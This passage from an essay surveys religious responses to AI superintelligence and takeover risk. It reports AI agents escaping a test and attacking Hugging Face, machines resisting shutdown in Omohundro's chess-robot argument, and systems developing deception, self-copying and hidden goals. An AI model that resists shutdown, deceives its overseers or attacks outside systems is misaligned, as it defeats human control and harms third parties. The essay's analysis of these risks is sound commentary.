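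AbuTaleb and colleagues tell a story that supports the objectors. When radio reached Arabia in the early twentieth century, some influential scholars suspected sorcery. King Abdulaziz had reciters in Mecca read the Qur'an into a transmitter while the scholars listened in Riyadh, more than 500 miles away, and the demonstration helped persuade them. This worked because trying out a radio was safe, but nobody can show that a superintelligence is harmless by switching one on.

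### Welcome, doubt and refusal

Muslim authors disagree about whether superintelligence is possible. Firdaus and colleagues report the prominent philosopher Osman Bakar's view that it will fail because nothing people make can surpass the prophetic intelligence of Muhammad. Even if he is right about prophecy, a machine would not need to rival a prophet to take over computer networks. They also discuss Enis Doko, who holds that whether something has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. He sees strong AI as compatible with Islam and even as support for belief in God. Neither view covers whether such a machine would obey people.

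Others welcome AI if Muslims build it. The National's *The Muslim world should develop halal AI ecosystems* (2025) calls for a council to certify systems and decide questions such as whether AI may lead prayers where there is no imam. Otherwise, it warns, Muslims may become consumers of other people's values. AbuTaleb and colleagues similarly want Muslim countries to have their own computing power and models, because a few mostly American companies control the technology. These proposals address the concentration of control, but they would do little to prevent machines from taking over and might make that more likely by bringing more developers into the race.

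Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?*, one of the more hostile responses, quotes Elon Musk's remark that humanity could be "a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence", a bootloader being a small program that starts a larger one. The essay takes this as evidence that some technologists regard people as raw material for a successor species. Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* is calmer, comparing AI to the Greek philosophy that medieval Muslims feared and then learned to control. The comparison doesn't address machines that escape control, because Greek philosophy could not act by itself.

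Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, is sceptical of predictions about AGI and thinks companies exaggerate what their systems are. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers in the Qur'an, who kept a tyrant in power by making ropes and staffs seem to come alive. He also draws on the story of the golden calf, in which al-Samiri persuaded the Israelites to melt down their valuables and make an idol, whose lowing convinced them to worship it. Chaudhary argues that companies similarly melt down humanity's art and writing to make machines that talk, and that some people have begun to venerate the result.

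He therefore fears rulers and idols, and as a remedy he proposes that individuals and communities have the right to refuse AI in their devices, services and institutions without suffering for it. This right would protect them against a gradual handover, because people who had kept their own ways of doing things could go back to them. It would not protect them from a takeover, which could affect people who had refused AI, just as OpenAI's test involved Hugging Face without its agreement.

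## What do Hindu and Buddhist thinkers say?

Jewish, Christian and Muslim writers on AI begin with a God who created human beings and gave them a special place. Buddhists do not believe in such a creator, and they deny that anyone has a permanent self. Most Hindus do believe in an eternal self, which passes through many lives, but they have no shared creed about what a machine could be. Few authors in either tradition discuss a machine takeover. The Future of Life Institute's series of guest essays includes one by a Hindu and one by a Buddhist, and both writers worry mainly that people will gradually hand control to machines.

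### No soul to lack

The best-known Buddhist argument against a permanent self is in *The Questions of King Milinda*, a dialogue written about two thousand years ago. The monk Nagasena tells the king that "Nagasena" is only a name and that no lasting person stands behind it. The king asks who, then, wears the robes and keeps the vows. Nagasena responds by asking about the chariot the king came in. They agree that the chariot is not its axle, wheels or pole, nor anything apart from them. Nagasena concludes that "person", like "chariot", is a convenient name for parts that work together.

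Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, come closer than Nagasena did to asking whether a machine could become a person. They cite his chariot parable to support their view that living things are processes rather than fixed objects. They note that Adam named a set list of animals in Eden, whereas Buddhist concern for "all sentient beings" could also include cyborgs, robots that biologists make from frog cells, and software. They ask the reader to imagine a spouse who receives an artificial kidney, then several more organs, then part of a brain. Since no single operation turns a person into a machine, they conclude that our duties to a being cannot depend on its material or its origin.

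Many Christian arguments, including the Vatican's in 2025, depend on a distinction between creatures with souls and machines without them. Buddhists deny that anyone has a soul of that kind, so in their view a machine can't be inferior for lacking one. But they still distinguish sentient beings from stones and chariots, and denying the self doesn't settle which group a computer belongs to.

According to Buddhistdoor, James Hughes, a sociologist and former Buddhist monk, argues that a sentient machine would need human failings, because self-awareness comes only with the illusion of a self and a craving for that self. Building such a machine would pose a moral dilemma for a Buddhist engineer, since Buddhism teaches that a being that craves also suffers. The machine would also have a motive to resist being switched off. Building it without feelings would not remove the danger, since Omohundro's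 hypothetical chess robot resists without craving anything. The same article raises the possibility, rarely mentioned by Buddhist writers, that people will destroy themselves by creating an AI with "a malevolent will against us". The secular argument for this danger does not depend on the AI being malevolent.

### Craving in the system

Buddhists trace suffering to craving and to ignorance of how things really are. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025), a philosopher at the East-West Center in Honolulu, finds both in the business of capturing attention online. What people look at reveals what matters to them, and companies use this information to predict what people want and then to influence it, which strengthens the craving. People who cannot direct their own attention cannot form intentions freely either, and then "the line between choice and compulsion dissolves".

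Hershock calls the gradual handover of human decisions to machines an existential risk, and he expects AI's risks to arrive within one or two decades. The term fits only if the damage would be permanent, and he offers no measurements, only a comparison with climate change, which also grew through feedback loops before people understood them. But his argument does suggest how the handover could become irreversible, because people would first have to want their decisions back, and by then machines would be shaping what they want.

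Hershock also distinguishes the alignment problem, which is how to give designers and users what they want from AI, from an "alignment predicament", in which people's wants conflict and AI amplifies the conflict. Pope Leo and Noreen Herzfeld ask whose values a machine should follow. Hershock goes further, arguing that a machine that perfectly served a greedy or distracted person would make that person greedier or more distracted. He wants technology that supports human skills instead of replacing them, and many ethical traditions that correct one another rather than a single global code, but neither would stop a machine that had escaped human control.

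The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom sees a similar fault in the builders. He told The Good Robot that technology can violate Buddhist ethics when technologists isolate themselves and use it to enrich only themselves or their egos. That is a fair Buddhist description of the race between AI companies. The magazine Tricycle mentions the warnings of human extinction but soon moves on to deepfakes, biased algorithms and the illusory nature of the world. Craving and delusion explain quite well why people might build a dangerous machine, but they are less helpful for understanding what it would do afterwards.

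### Would wider care make a machine safe?

Doctor and colleagues have a more hopeful idea, which depends on some technical definitions. "Stress" is the gap between how things are and how an agent wants them to be, and they offer the word as a rendering of *duhkha*, the Buddhist term usually translated as "suffering". "Care" is concern for closing that gap, and "intelligence" is the ability to find ways to close it. They measure an agent by the largest goals it can pursue across space and time. A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog probably cannot care about something 100 miles away in two months' time, while people can care about events after their own deaths.

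Care can also grow. Some cells have channels that pass signals directly to neighbouring cells, so a cell cannot distinguish its own injury from its neighbour's. If it harms the neighbour, it is soon affected too. These cells cooperate without becoming less selfish, because the self they serve has grown to include their neighbours.

In Mahayana Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who vows to reach awakening for the sake of all sentient beings. Doctor and colleagues argue that this vow immediately makes a person's care infinite, though their powers remain human. They recommend the vow as a design principle for AI and think wider care would make a system more intelligent as well as more compassionate. If great intelligence required concern for others, that would undermine the second premise of the secular case, that ability does not bring good aims.

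But "care" in this sense means the scale of a system's goals, and large goals need not be kind. Someone could vow to subjugate everyone throughout time and space. Doctor and colleagues answer that this person's wishes are limited and predictable because they all concern one person's pleasure, whereas a bodhisattva has to learn what countless different beings need. They then raise the harder case of Māra, the tempter who tried to prevent the Buddha's awakening. Māra can be understood as wanting nothing for himself and attending to all beings in the universe only to keep them from awakening. They answer that he only preserves things as they are, which takes less measuring and changing than the bodhisattva's endless work of transformation.

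This answer is weak. If beings keep trying to wake up, stopping them all might take as much knowledge as helping them. Even if Māra is less intelligent than a bodhisattva, he could be far more intelligent than any human, and the secular argument requires only that. Narrow goals don't make an agent safe either, since Omohundro's dangerous robot cares only about chess. Doctor and colleagues themselves accept that what an agent can bring about may extend beyond what it cares about. An AI that can bring about a great deal but cares about little is close to what Bostrom fears.

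So they give engineers a reason to aim for wide care, but no reason to expect it to come with intelligence. Hongladarom's approach in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020) fits the premise better. He requires technical and ethical excellence together, an ideal he calls "machine enlightenment". Requiring both suggests he doesn't assume that technical excellence produces ethical excellence.

Even a genuinely kind machine might not stay under human control. The bodhisattva's vow covers all sentient beings, most of which are not human. A machine that followed the vow might forbid people to farm animals, or refuse to be switched off while any being was still suffering.

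Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, accept much more of the secular case. They grant that capable systems may seek power and develop hidden goals, and that safety methods which work today may fail on stronger systems. They compare controlling a superintelligence from outside to a chess novice trying to outmanoeuvre a grandmaster. They therefore want to build four Buddhist principles into the way a system understands the world:

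- **Mindfulness:** it watches its own processes and notices new goals as they arise.
- **Emptiness:** it treats its goals and beliefs as approximate and dependent on context, so it does not cling to them.
- **Non-duality:** it draws no strict line between itself and others, so it has less reason to treat them as opponents.
- **Boundless care:** it wants all beings to flourish, without favourites.

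Emptiness is the most promising of these against Omohundro's argument, because the chess robot is dangerous through pursuing its goal single-mindedly. But a system that held every goal loosely might also hold its compassion or its instructions loosely. The human record is mixed too, as the historian Brian Victoria has documented Japanese Zen teachers who used the doctrine of no-self to encourage soldiers to kill and die for the empire.

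Laukkonen and colleagues also ran a small test in which they prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to reflect on the principles. Its score improved on AILuminate, a benchmark of how safely chatbots answer hazardous requests, particularly when the prompt combined the principles. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers put the principles in a prompt, not in the model's understanding of the world, and a chatbot that answers safely may behave quite differently when it works unsupervised for hours as an agent.

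### The demon and the boon

Few of the old Indian stories about dangerous power involve machines. In The Conversation, the historian Adrienne Mayor retells a Buddhist legend that does. King Ajatasatru posts robot warriors to guard the Buddha's relics, and they are still following his order when the emperor Ashoka arrives some two centuries later, long after the death of the king who could have cancelled it. South First's *When myth imagined machines* (2026) claims that many ancient Indian texts contained visions of AI, but this reads a modern idea back into them.

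Indian commentators have applied the story of the demon Bhasmasura to AI. Bhasmasura performs austerities until the god Shiva offers him a boon. He asks for the power to turn anyone to ash by touching their head, and Shiva grants it. Bhasmasura immediately tries to touch Shiva, who cannot take the gift back and has to run. The god Vishnu then appears as Mohini, a beautiful dancer, and gets the demon to copy her steps. When she puts a hand on her own head, he does the same and burns. In an older Sanskrit version, in the *Bhagavata Purana* (10.88), the demon is named Vrika, and Vishnu comes as a young student who persuades him that the boon is probably worthless and that he should test it on himself.

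Rajnath Singh, India's defence minister, used the Bhasmasura story at a security summit on 30 April 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Rajnath Singh on AI's dual-use dilemma, compares it to 'Bhasmasur'* quotes him on a general-purpose model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and NDTV carried the same remarks. He said the model could strengthen banks, hospitals and the power grid, or destroy them "in the wrong hands". Singh compared the model itself to Bhasmasura, but the danger he described was misuse. Less than three months later, OpenAI's agents used hacking skills against Hugging Face without any criminal getting hold of them. The myth fits that case at least as well, because nobody else directs Bhasmasura when he turns on Shiva.

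An article from DRAS instead draws a lesson about literal instructions, and attributes such failures mostly to loopholes in the limits people set for a model. Shiva's boon exempted neither Shiva nor Bhasmasura, so Bhasmasura could turn it on Shiva, but Vishnu could also turn it on Bhasmasura. DRAS adds that such rescues are very rare. Wiener drew much the same warning from "The Monkey's Paw", but Bhasmasura, unlike the paw, has desires of his own and attacks on purpose. Shiva also lacked the safeguard available to Elijah of Chelm, who could stop his golem by erasing a letter.

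MP-IDSA's *Dealing With the Artificial General Intelligence Brahmastra*, an essay from an Indian defence institute, is one of the few Hindu texts to discuss loss of control directly. It warns that an AGI could stop being a tool, improve and copy itself, deceive people and act for its own preservation. It compares AGI to the Brahmastra, the most powerful weapon of the age in the *Mahabharata*, an Indian war epic. Near the end of the war, the warrior Ashwatthama fires the Brahmastra in anger. His enemy Arjuna fires one too, but sees what will happen and calls it back. Ashwatthama doesn't know how to recall his, and it strikes an unborn child, whom only a god can save.

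The essay concludes that dharma, or righteousness, should guide who holds such power, and that nobody should build an AGI unless someone answers for the consequences. It proposes an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and sends evaluators to check that countries follow them. These are the author's personal views, not those of the institute or the Indian government. The Brahmastra has no aims of its own, so the story supports the fear of an irreversible mistake better than the fear of takeover. The story also casts doubt on choosing worthy people to hold such power, since Ashwatthama learned the weapon from his father, Drona, a revered teacher who misjudged his own son. The essay also calls AGI inevitable, which makes setting a condition on building it seem rather hopeless.

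### Duty and action through a machine

Dharma also means duty, which for Hindus traditionally depends on a person's role and stage of life. Karma is action and the consequences it brings the person who acts, in this life or a later one. No traditional text explains whose karma it is when a machine acts, but some deal with indirect harm. The *Yoga Sutras* (2.34) count violence whether people commit it, get others to commit it, or approve of it. The *Laws of Manu* (5.51) count as slayers all those who permit an animal to be killed for meat, kill it, cut it up, buy or sell the meat, cook it, serve it or eat it.

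By analogy, the developers, investors and users of a harmful AI system would all bear responsibility for it, and none of them could escape it by blaming the next person. The rabbis' rule about fire instead places liability on whoever completed the danger. Manu's approach makes responsibility harder to evade, but it is less help to a court deciding who should pay, or to an engineer wondering whether stopping the machine is his job.

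Buddhists give more weight to intention, which the Buddha identified with karma (*Anguttara Nikaya* 6.63). Under the monastic code, a monk who digs a pit so that someone will fall in and die is as guilty as if he had killed the person directly. An engineer who built a machine to kill would be in the same position. A company that only wanted to test its model, and lost control of it, is harder to judge, though Buddhist teachers also condemn heedlessness.

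Pandya (2024), in *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, worries that people will stop acting at all. Pandya is a former psychiatrist and a leader of the All World Gayatri Pariwar, a Hindu movement that claims 100 million members. He argues that if machines make the decisions, people lose the responsibility through which they grow spiritually and move towards *moksha*, liberation from rebirth. He writes that human beings are "slowly becoming irrelevant". He bases his argument on *purushartha*, which he translates as free will. The University of Glasgow's *How AI could change our relationship with religion* gives the term's usual meaning, the four aims of human life, but correcting this would not undermine his argument. He could also have quoted the *Bhagavad Gita* (3.35), where Krishna teaches that it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well. On that principle,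 a machine should not be given a judge's or a parent's duty just because it would perform it better.

Pandya's essay does not discuss takeover, although Stuart Russell attended a conference on AI and spirituality that Pandya hosted in Haridwar in September 2025. Other writers have discussed the concentration of control over AI. An article from AI and Faith points out that dharma rests on no single book, so whoever owns an AI system can train it on the version of Hinduism they prefer. *Making artificial intelligence into a deity* (2025), a thesis from the University of British Columbia, finds that people who describe AI as a higher consciousness draw on Advaita, the Hindu philosophy of non-dualism, and links this language to caste and power in Silicon Valley.

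Katir (2026), in *Why Hindus Should be AI Optimists*, looks forward to much of what Pandya dreads. He imagines machines doing the work that 95 per cent of people now do, which would free them to meditate, as traditionally only renunciates and the old could. Hindus have long disagreed about whether to seek liberation by doing their duties or by giving them up, and the *Gita* mostly supports Pandya's position.

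Katir calls it "profoundly unlikely" that AI will cause a catastrophe, whether through autonomous weapons that escalate a war or terrorists who use AI to make a bioweapon, because he believes the gods steer events on earth. That is his own opinion, and the Hindu epics give it little support. In the *Mahabharata*, for example, Krishna, whom many Hindus worship as God, drives Arjuna's chariot through a war that kills nearly everyone who fights in it.

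## What have Protestant leaders and interfaith groups asked for?

Protestants have no pope, so a Protestant statement on AI commits only the people who sign it or the denomination that votes for it. Evangelicals, who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, have been the most active Protestants in the United States. They have written principles for their churches and lobbied the president and Congress.

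### The evangelical statement of 2019

On 11 April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released an evangelical statement of principles on AI. About 65 leaders endorsed it at first, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). The statement has twelve articles, each with affirmations and denials, on subjects including medicine, sex, work, privacy and war.

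The signatories reason from the first chapter of Genesis, where God makes humans in his image and gives them dominion over the earth. Evangelicals understand this dominion as managing the earth on God's behalf, and so believe people have no right to give it away. The signatories deny that any technology "should ever be used to usurp or subvert the dominion and stewardship" that God gave to humanity alone. In the third article, they deny that people may cede moral responsibility to any AI, because God will judge people for their own actions and those of their tools. Muslim writers reach a similar conclusion from the Qur'an's verse about the trust.

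This is an argument against gradually handing control to machines. It hardly addresses machines taking control themselves, since a technology "used to usurp" has a human user. In the last article, the signatories say they "do not fear what is to come" because they believe nothing people create can defeat God's plan.

David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, found the statement stronger on theology than on practical problems. Tripp Parker, a machine-learning leader at Amazon who had reviewed a draft, called it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the people who develop AI. The omission matters because a belief in sin gives Christians a reason to expect ambitious companies to cut corners. Others wanted a wider range of theology. The ERLC replied that it had never claimed to speak for all evangelicals.

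The Southern Baptists followed the statement with a resolution in 2023. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes it as probably the first from a major denomination on the ethics of AI. The resolution calls for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using the technology. In June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders issued Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry*, which advises ministers to be honest and trustworthy when they use AI. Neither text is mainly about machines escaping human control.

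Russell Moore said in 2019, when he led the ERLC, that AI kept him awake at night. By September 2026 his concern was much closer to a machine takeover. In *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, Moore (2026) takes company heads seriously when they agree that their systems are almost beyond human control, and asks why no one cares.

### The letter to President Trump

Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez published an open letter to President Trump, "Christianity in the Age of AI: An Appeal for Wise Leadership", on 21 May 2025. Moore founded a public relations firm and had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign. Rodriguez, who leads a network of Hispanic churches, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. The Christian Post counted about a dozen signatories (*Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*), and Parks (2025) counted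 18 (*Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership*).

They want America to move quickly on powerful tools for medicine and other practical uses, but they address the risk of takeover by rejecting "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They also worry about jobs, citing warnings from Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman that AI could replace workers in most industries. They ask Trump to create an advisory council, or assign an existing body, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do.

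The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down. They want the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly", and they insist that America must win the AI race, though not "at any cost". Perrigo explains in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Trump saw this as a race with China to reach AGI first. In that race, the winner may be whoever first builds the kind of machine the signatories reject, and they do not tell the president whether to give up the race or accept such a machine. They could answer that a country can win by having the best medical and industrial tools, but the leading companies are not competing only for those.

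The religious argument in the letter is rather thin. Moore and Rodriguez say that Trump leads the world by "Divine Providence" and that religion is wisdom accumulated over centuries. They also say that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world in which work is no longer necessary. This is an exaggeration, because Katir, the Hindu optimist, looks forward to such a world, and in Genesis painful toil is a punishment for Adam's disobedience.

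The 2019 theology would support the letter better. If God made people stewards of the earth, they may build very powerful tools to help them, but not a machine that takes control of the earth from them. This explains how someone can welcome AI for medicine and still oppose an uncontrollable AI. The argument does not settle whether engineers could learn to control a machine smarter than they are.

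### Adventist, Latter-day Saint and Orthodox views

William Jones writes in *God, Humanity and AI* (2025) that "superhuman autonomous systems would be, by nature, uncontrollable." The essay first appeared in *Liberty*, a magazine on religious freedom, and a website of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant denomination, reprinted it in November 2025. It is not Adventist doctrine. Jones is probably the man of that name who runs the Future of Life Institute's work with religions, although the reprint gives no affiliation.

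If such machines are uncontrollable "by nature", as Jones claims, only a permanent ban makes sense, whereas if nobody yet knows how to control them, as Moore and Rodriguez put it, research might one day make them acceptable. Jones offers no argument for his claim, and his footnote to it cites a news article about OpenAI's plans. He does cite Somani and colleagues on early signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models. Those signs are a reason to worry, but they do not prove that control is impossible.

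Jones also expects people to keep ceding control gradually even if AI does not suddenly leap ahead. He fears for religious freedom if believers face AI systems with superhuman powers of manipulation, whether "an atheistic elite" controls them or nobody does. He proposes some combination of licensing, safety standards and legal liability for companies.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, whose members are often called Mormons, has a central leadership that can instruct the whole church. In 2025 it updated its General Handbook to caution that AI "cannot replace the gift of divine inspiration". Gerrit Gong, one of its twelve apostles, has made the same point in speeches, and the church quotes him as saying that AI cannot "generate truth from God". At an interfaith council in Istanbul in July 2025, he asked religious groups to help people understand that AI is not God, to use it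 for good, and to promote AI that is safe, ethical and trustworthy. His main concerns are that people will depend on AI spiritually and that a few people will control it, and he objected to a small group of developers deciding what its morals should be.

Richardson (2026), in *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, presents an Eastern Orthodox view that draws on Elizabeta Kitanovich, a theologian in Brussels, rather than a ruling by bishops. In this view, each person is an icon of God, and freedom is the ability to move towards the good in communion with God and other people. A machine cannot repent or love, so it cannot bear responsibility, and it may assist human decisions but never replace them. This argument is again mainly about people gradually handing control to machines. But Kitanovich also holds that intelligence without wisdom, conscience and love is dangerous, which is close to the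 second premise of the secular case, that a capable machine will not necessarily have good aims.

The World Council of Churches, to which many Orthodox and Protestant churches belong, asked governments in June 2023 to work towards a shared international standard for regulating AI. One of its officials, Peter Prove, was much blunter in a personal post after Pope Leo's encyclical, though he was giving his own opinion and not the council's position. Ecumenical News' *Disarmament of artificial intelligence message by Pope Leo backed by ecumenical groups* quotes him as saying that developers should have built AGI in the equivalent of a level 4 biohazard facility, the kind of laboratory that handles the deadliest viruses. His comparison is about the risk of escape, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test computers that July.

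### The red line in Rome

Representatives of Judaism and Islam endorsed the Rome Call of 2020 some time after the first signing, and leaders of Eastern religions signed it in Hiroshima in 2024. The Call's principles do not cover machines that people cannot stop.

Jewish and Christian leaders addressed the prospect of machines overtaking human control in a joint statement on AI ethics signed in Rome in October 2025. Deseret News (2025) dates the signing to 22 October, while Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* gives 23 October. The American Security Foundation sponsored the meeting, which about 40 people attended. Signatories included Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Kristine Torjesen of the Christian science organisation BioLogos, the Israeli scholar Micah Goodman and Rabbi David Bashevkin. The National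 Association of Evangelicals reported that participants had signed the Rome Call, but the joint statement only cites it.

The signatories believe that God made all people in his image, with a capacity to create alongside him and a responsibility to look after humanity and the world. They conclude that believers must help keep AI "secure, safe, ethical, and under human control". They ask for accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, respect for human dignity and the common good, independent evaluation, and protection for children. They also refuse to worship AI, whatever it achieves.

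They then draw a "collective moral red line" against anyone developing superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public". No other joint religious statement of the period addresses takeover so plainly. This condition has the same weakness as Paolo Benanti's two, because "we" could mean the signatories, scientists, governments or everyone.

The resemblance to Benanti's demands looks more like the work of one network than like several religions reaching the same conclusion independently. On 12 September 2025, Benanti led a working group at the Vatican that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The group sent Pope Leo an appeal for moral red lines, including a prohibition on superintelligence. Benanti then helped open the October meeting in Rome, and the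 institute issued its own call for a prohibition that same month. Richardson says that Christian, Jewish, Hindu, Sikh and African religious leaders supported the institute's call, but she names none of them, so their authority is hard to judge.

Much of the discussion in Rome was about other dangers, especially chatbots that harm children. Tyler Deaton, who founded the sponsoring organisation, called AI the greatest current threat to religious freedom. Gong presented plans for computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities to grade how accurately AI systems describe religions, and Deaton wanted believers to use their "consumer power" to make companies change. These efforts might well improve how accurately chatbots describe Judaism, but they would do little about superintelligence, because a company can develop a dangerous model long before consumers can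 refuse to buy it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test inside OpenAI.

### From Athens to the autumn of 2026

The same coalition met in Athens on 26 May 2026, the day after the Vatican published Leo's encyclical. Participants reaffirmed the Rome statement and launched a project called Moral Compass, according to the National Association of Evangelicals' *Athens Summit Moves AI Ethics From Principles to Action*. The project brings together religious and technical people, trains faith leaders, and develops tools to measure how AI systems handle religion and ethics.

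In Athens, Gong presented the first studies from the four universities, which found systematic religious bias in current AI systems. According to Church News' *A vision of the best outcome for people of faith* (2026), he said that AI will not reach its full potential "until we make it as morally good as we make it powerful". He wants people from many traditions to test models continually. Harris Bor, a rabbi from London, complained that a few people hold AI's power. An approving editorial in Deseret News (2026) concluded that the world cannot stop the technology and should therefore work on its morals. This is hard to reconcile with the statement the participants had just reaffirmed, whose red line requires that people be able to stop at least one kind of AI.

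In June six religious leaders in the United States issued a separate statement. Face2News' *Religions Want Moral-Ethical Guardrails as Artificial Intelligence Heads Towards Sentience* lists them as an Episcopal priest, a Greek Orthodox priest, a Methodist pastor, a rabbi, a Buddhist minister and the Hindu leader Rajan Zed. They want religions to actively help set moral limits for AI before it changes how people live. They mainly fear that machines will become sentient, though Zed adds that human survival seems to be at stake. They do not explain how sentience would lead to disaster.

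They also think that some AI systems might eventually deserve moral consideration. Richardson's paper, a draft for the G20 Interfaith Forum, instead asks governments never to grant AI legal personhood. The forum is an association that tries to bring religious views before the G20, a group of major economies. The draft, dated 9 May 2026, has these other requests for governments:

- Protect freedom of religion in AI policy.
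- Set up a global task force on AI and children's well-being.
- Create an international standard with regulatory oversight, under which companies would have to support dignified work, reduce environmental harm and offer AI cheaply or free to poorer countries.
- Ban autonomous weapons.

The paper also recommends that religious communities teach people about AI and test how well AI systems represent their beliefs. None of its recommendations mentions superintelligence or takeover. In *AI Innovation and Human Dignity*, another text from the forum, Wadsworth (2026) still described the paper as a discussion draft and invited comments before the annual meeting. The G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) scheduled that meeting for 15 to 17 October in Salt Lake City.

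In July, Nobel laureates meeting at the pope's summer residence signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) describes as an outgrowth of the encyclical. That month's attack on Hugging Face then led the Protestant press to discuss AI takeover. In September, Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover* covered the attack for British readers and cited an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Munroe (2026), in *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*, wrote that Christians "should be screaming from the rooftops". He attributes a 10 per cent risk by the end of the decade to the leaders of AI companies, a shorter deadline and more senior sources than in the British report. Both figures are personal estimates rather than measurements.

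Church bodies moved more slowly. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August, and the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement in October, according to Mint's *AI has a god problem*. The National Council of Churches, whose 37 member denominations have about 30 million people, met in Philadelphia from 12 to 16 October. Its board adopted statements on religious freedom, an execution, Cuba and voting, but none of them on AI. Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026) mentions only a breakfast discussion of AI and a plan for a longer meeting in early 2027.

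### Is a campaign group recruiting the churches?

The Future of Life Institute has been involved in many of these events. It says that its religious programme helps groups "voice their faith-specific concerns and hopes" and works with them to resist AI's harms. It began holding workshops in 2024, first in Cambridge and then at the Museum of the Bible in Washington. It supports Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint group that held a conference in Salt Lake City in November 2025. Richardson adds that the institute offers grants. *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* (Vish and Khan, 2026) describes a June 2026 meeting in Washington where the institute's religions team brought faith leaders, computer scientists and policy specialists together to discuss the encyclical.

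A sceptic could say that the institute is recruiting allies for a campaign it had already chosen. At the Vatican in October 2024, Tegmark urged the Church to draw a clear line between helpful tools and the "hubristic pursuit of a digital god AGI". Moore and Rodriguez's letter came out at an event where Tegmark and Johnnie Moore shared a panel, and the institute's representatives gave it to journalists. William Jones, who works for the institute, was one of three lead writers of the G20 paper, which describes the institute as the oldest and largest organisation of its kind.

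The institute's defenders can reply that religious concern came first. The Southern Baptists issued their principles in 2019, and Pope Francis was already discussing the ethics of AI by then. Perrigo sees the letter as a sign of growing ties between groups that share some worries. The religious groups have also kept their own priorities. The letter's signatories want America to win the AI race, and the G20 recommendations leave out superintelligence even though Jones helped write them.

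An argument is no weaker because a campaigner arranged the meeting where someone made it. But a politician who hears the same demand from an evangelical, a rabbi and a friar may assume they reached it independently, so organisers and signatories should disclose who paid and who drafted the text. Demands about uncontrollable machines or superintelligence were also more common in texts from the institute's circle than in those that churches wrote for themselves, at least before the summer of 2026.

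AI companies also try to win over clergy. In *The Black Church Writes AI's Next Chapter*, Lacey (2026), a Brooklyn pastor who features in an OpenAI report on faith, urges other pastors to start using AI tools and attend free training so that Black communities are not left behind. His advice warrants the same scrutiny as a letter that the institute helped to promote.

### Did anyone act on these requests?

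The clearest political success came in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on state and local AI laws. The National Association of Evangelicals had lobbied against the ban, and Latter-day Saint women and Latino evangelicals had joined an open letter opposing it. But Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally, also campaigned against it, and a poll by the Institute for Family Studies found that Americans opposed it by three to one. Nobody can say how many votes the churches changed, and defeating the ban did not itself restrict any AI system.

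Moore and Rodriguez had less visible success with Trump. L.A. Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he dismissed the fear of an AI takeover as a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Later that month he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an agreement under which the companies police themselves, with external auditors and an oversight committee. CBN's *Tech Leaders Agree to 'Self-Police' AI* does not connect the agreement with the evangelical letter. The agreement also lacks the council the letter asked for to advise the government on what AI should do.

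The interfaith forum's recommendations have had no demonstrable effect on the G20 either. The G20 (2026) issued AI objectives on 2 September that open with productivity, competitiveness and industrial growth. The forum planned to present its final recommendations to the leaders' summit in Miami in December, according to the Berkley Center's *Raising Religious and Interfaith Voices on the Global Agenda* (2026).

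Companies have become more willing to listen to religious leaders. In late October, PBS News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026) reported that executives were asking faith leaders for advice and admitting that laboratories could not answer moral questions alone. There is no public evidence that a religious appeal has delayed a model or changed how a company contains one. The training pauses of 2026 followed break-ins and other security failures.

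AI companies can also try to influence churches. Mint mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic tried and failed to change the Vatican's view on whether AI could be conscious. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded that he was very uncomfortable with people giving AI models religious force or surrendering their judgement to them, which he called "a real safety issue".

Catholic bishops in the United States have applied more direct pressure. About seven experts from four technology companies spoke privately with some 30 bishops for two and a half hours, according to Blaze Media's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026). More than a dozen bishops then asked members of Congress for AI safeguards, and on 16 September the bishops' conference announced a task force on AI. WFTV's *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* reports that the conference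 approved new investment rules in November. Under these rules, it will not invest in companies whose AI fails to safeguard human dignity. This could cost a company money, but only if the bishops decide which companies fail.

### What do believers think?

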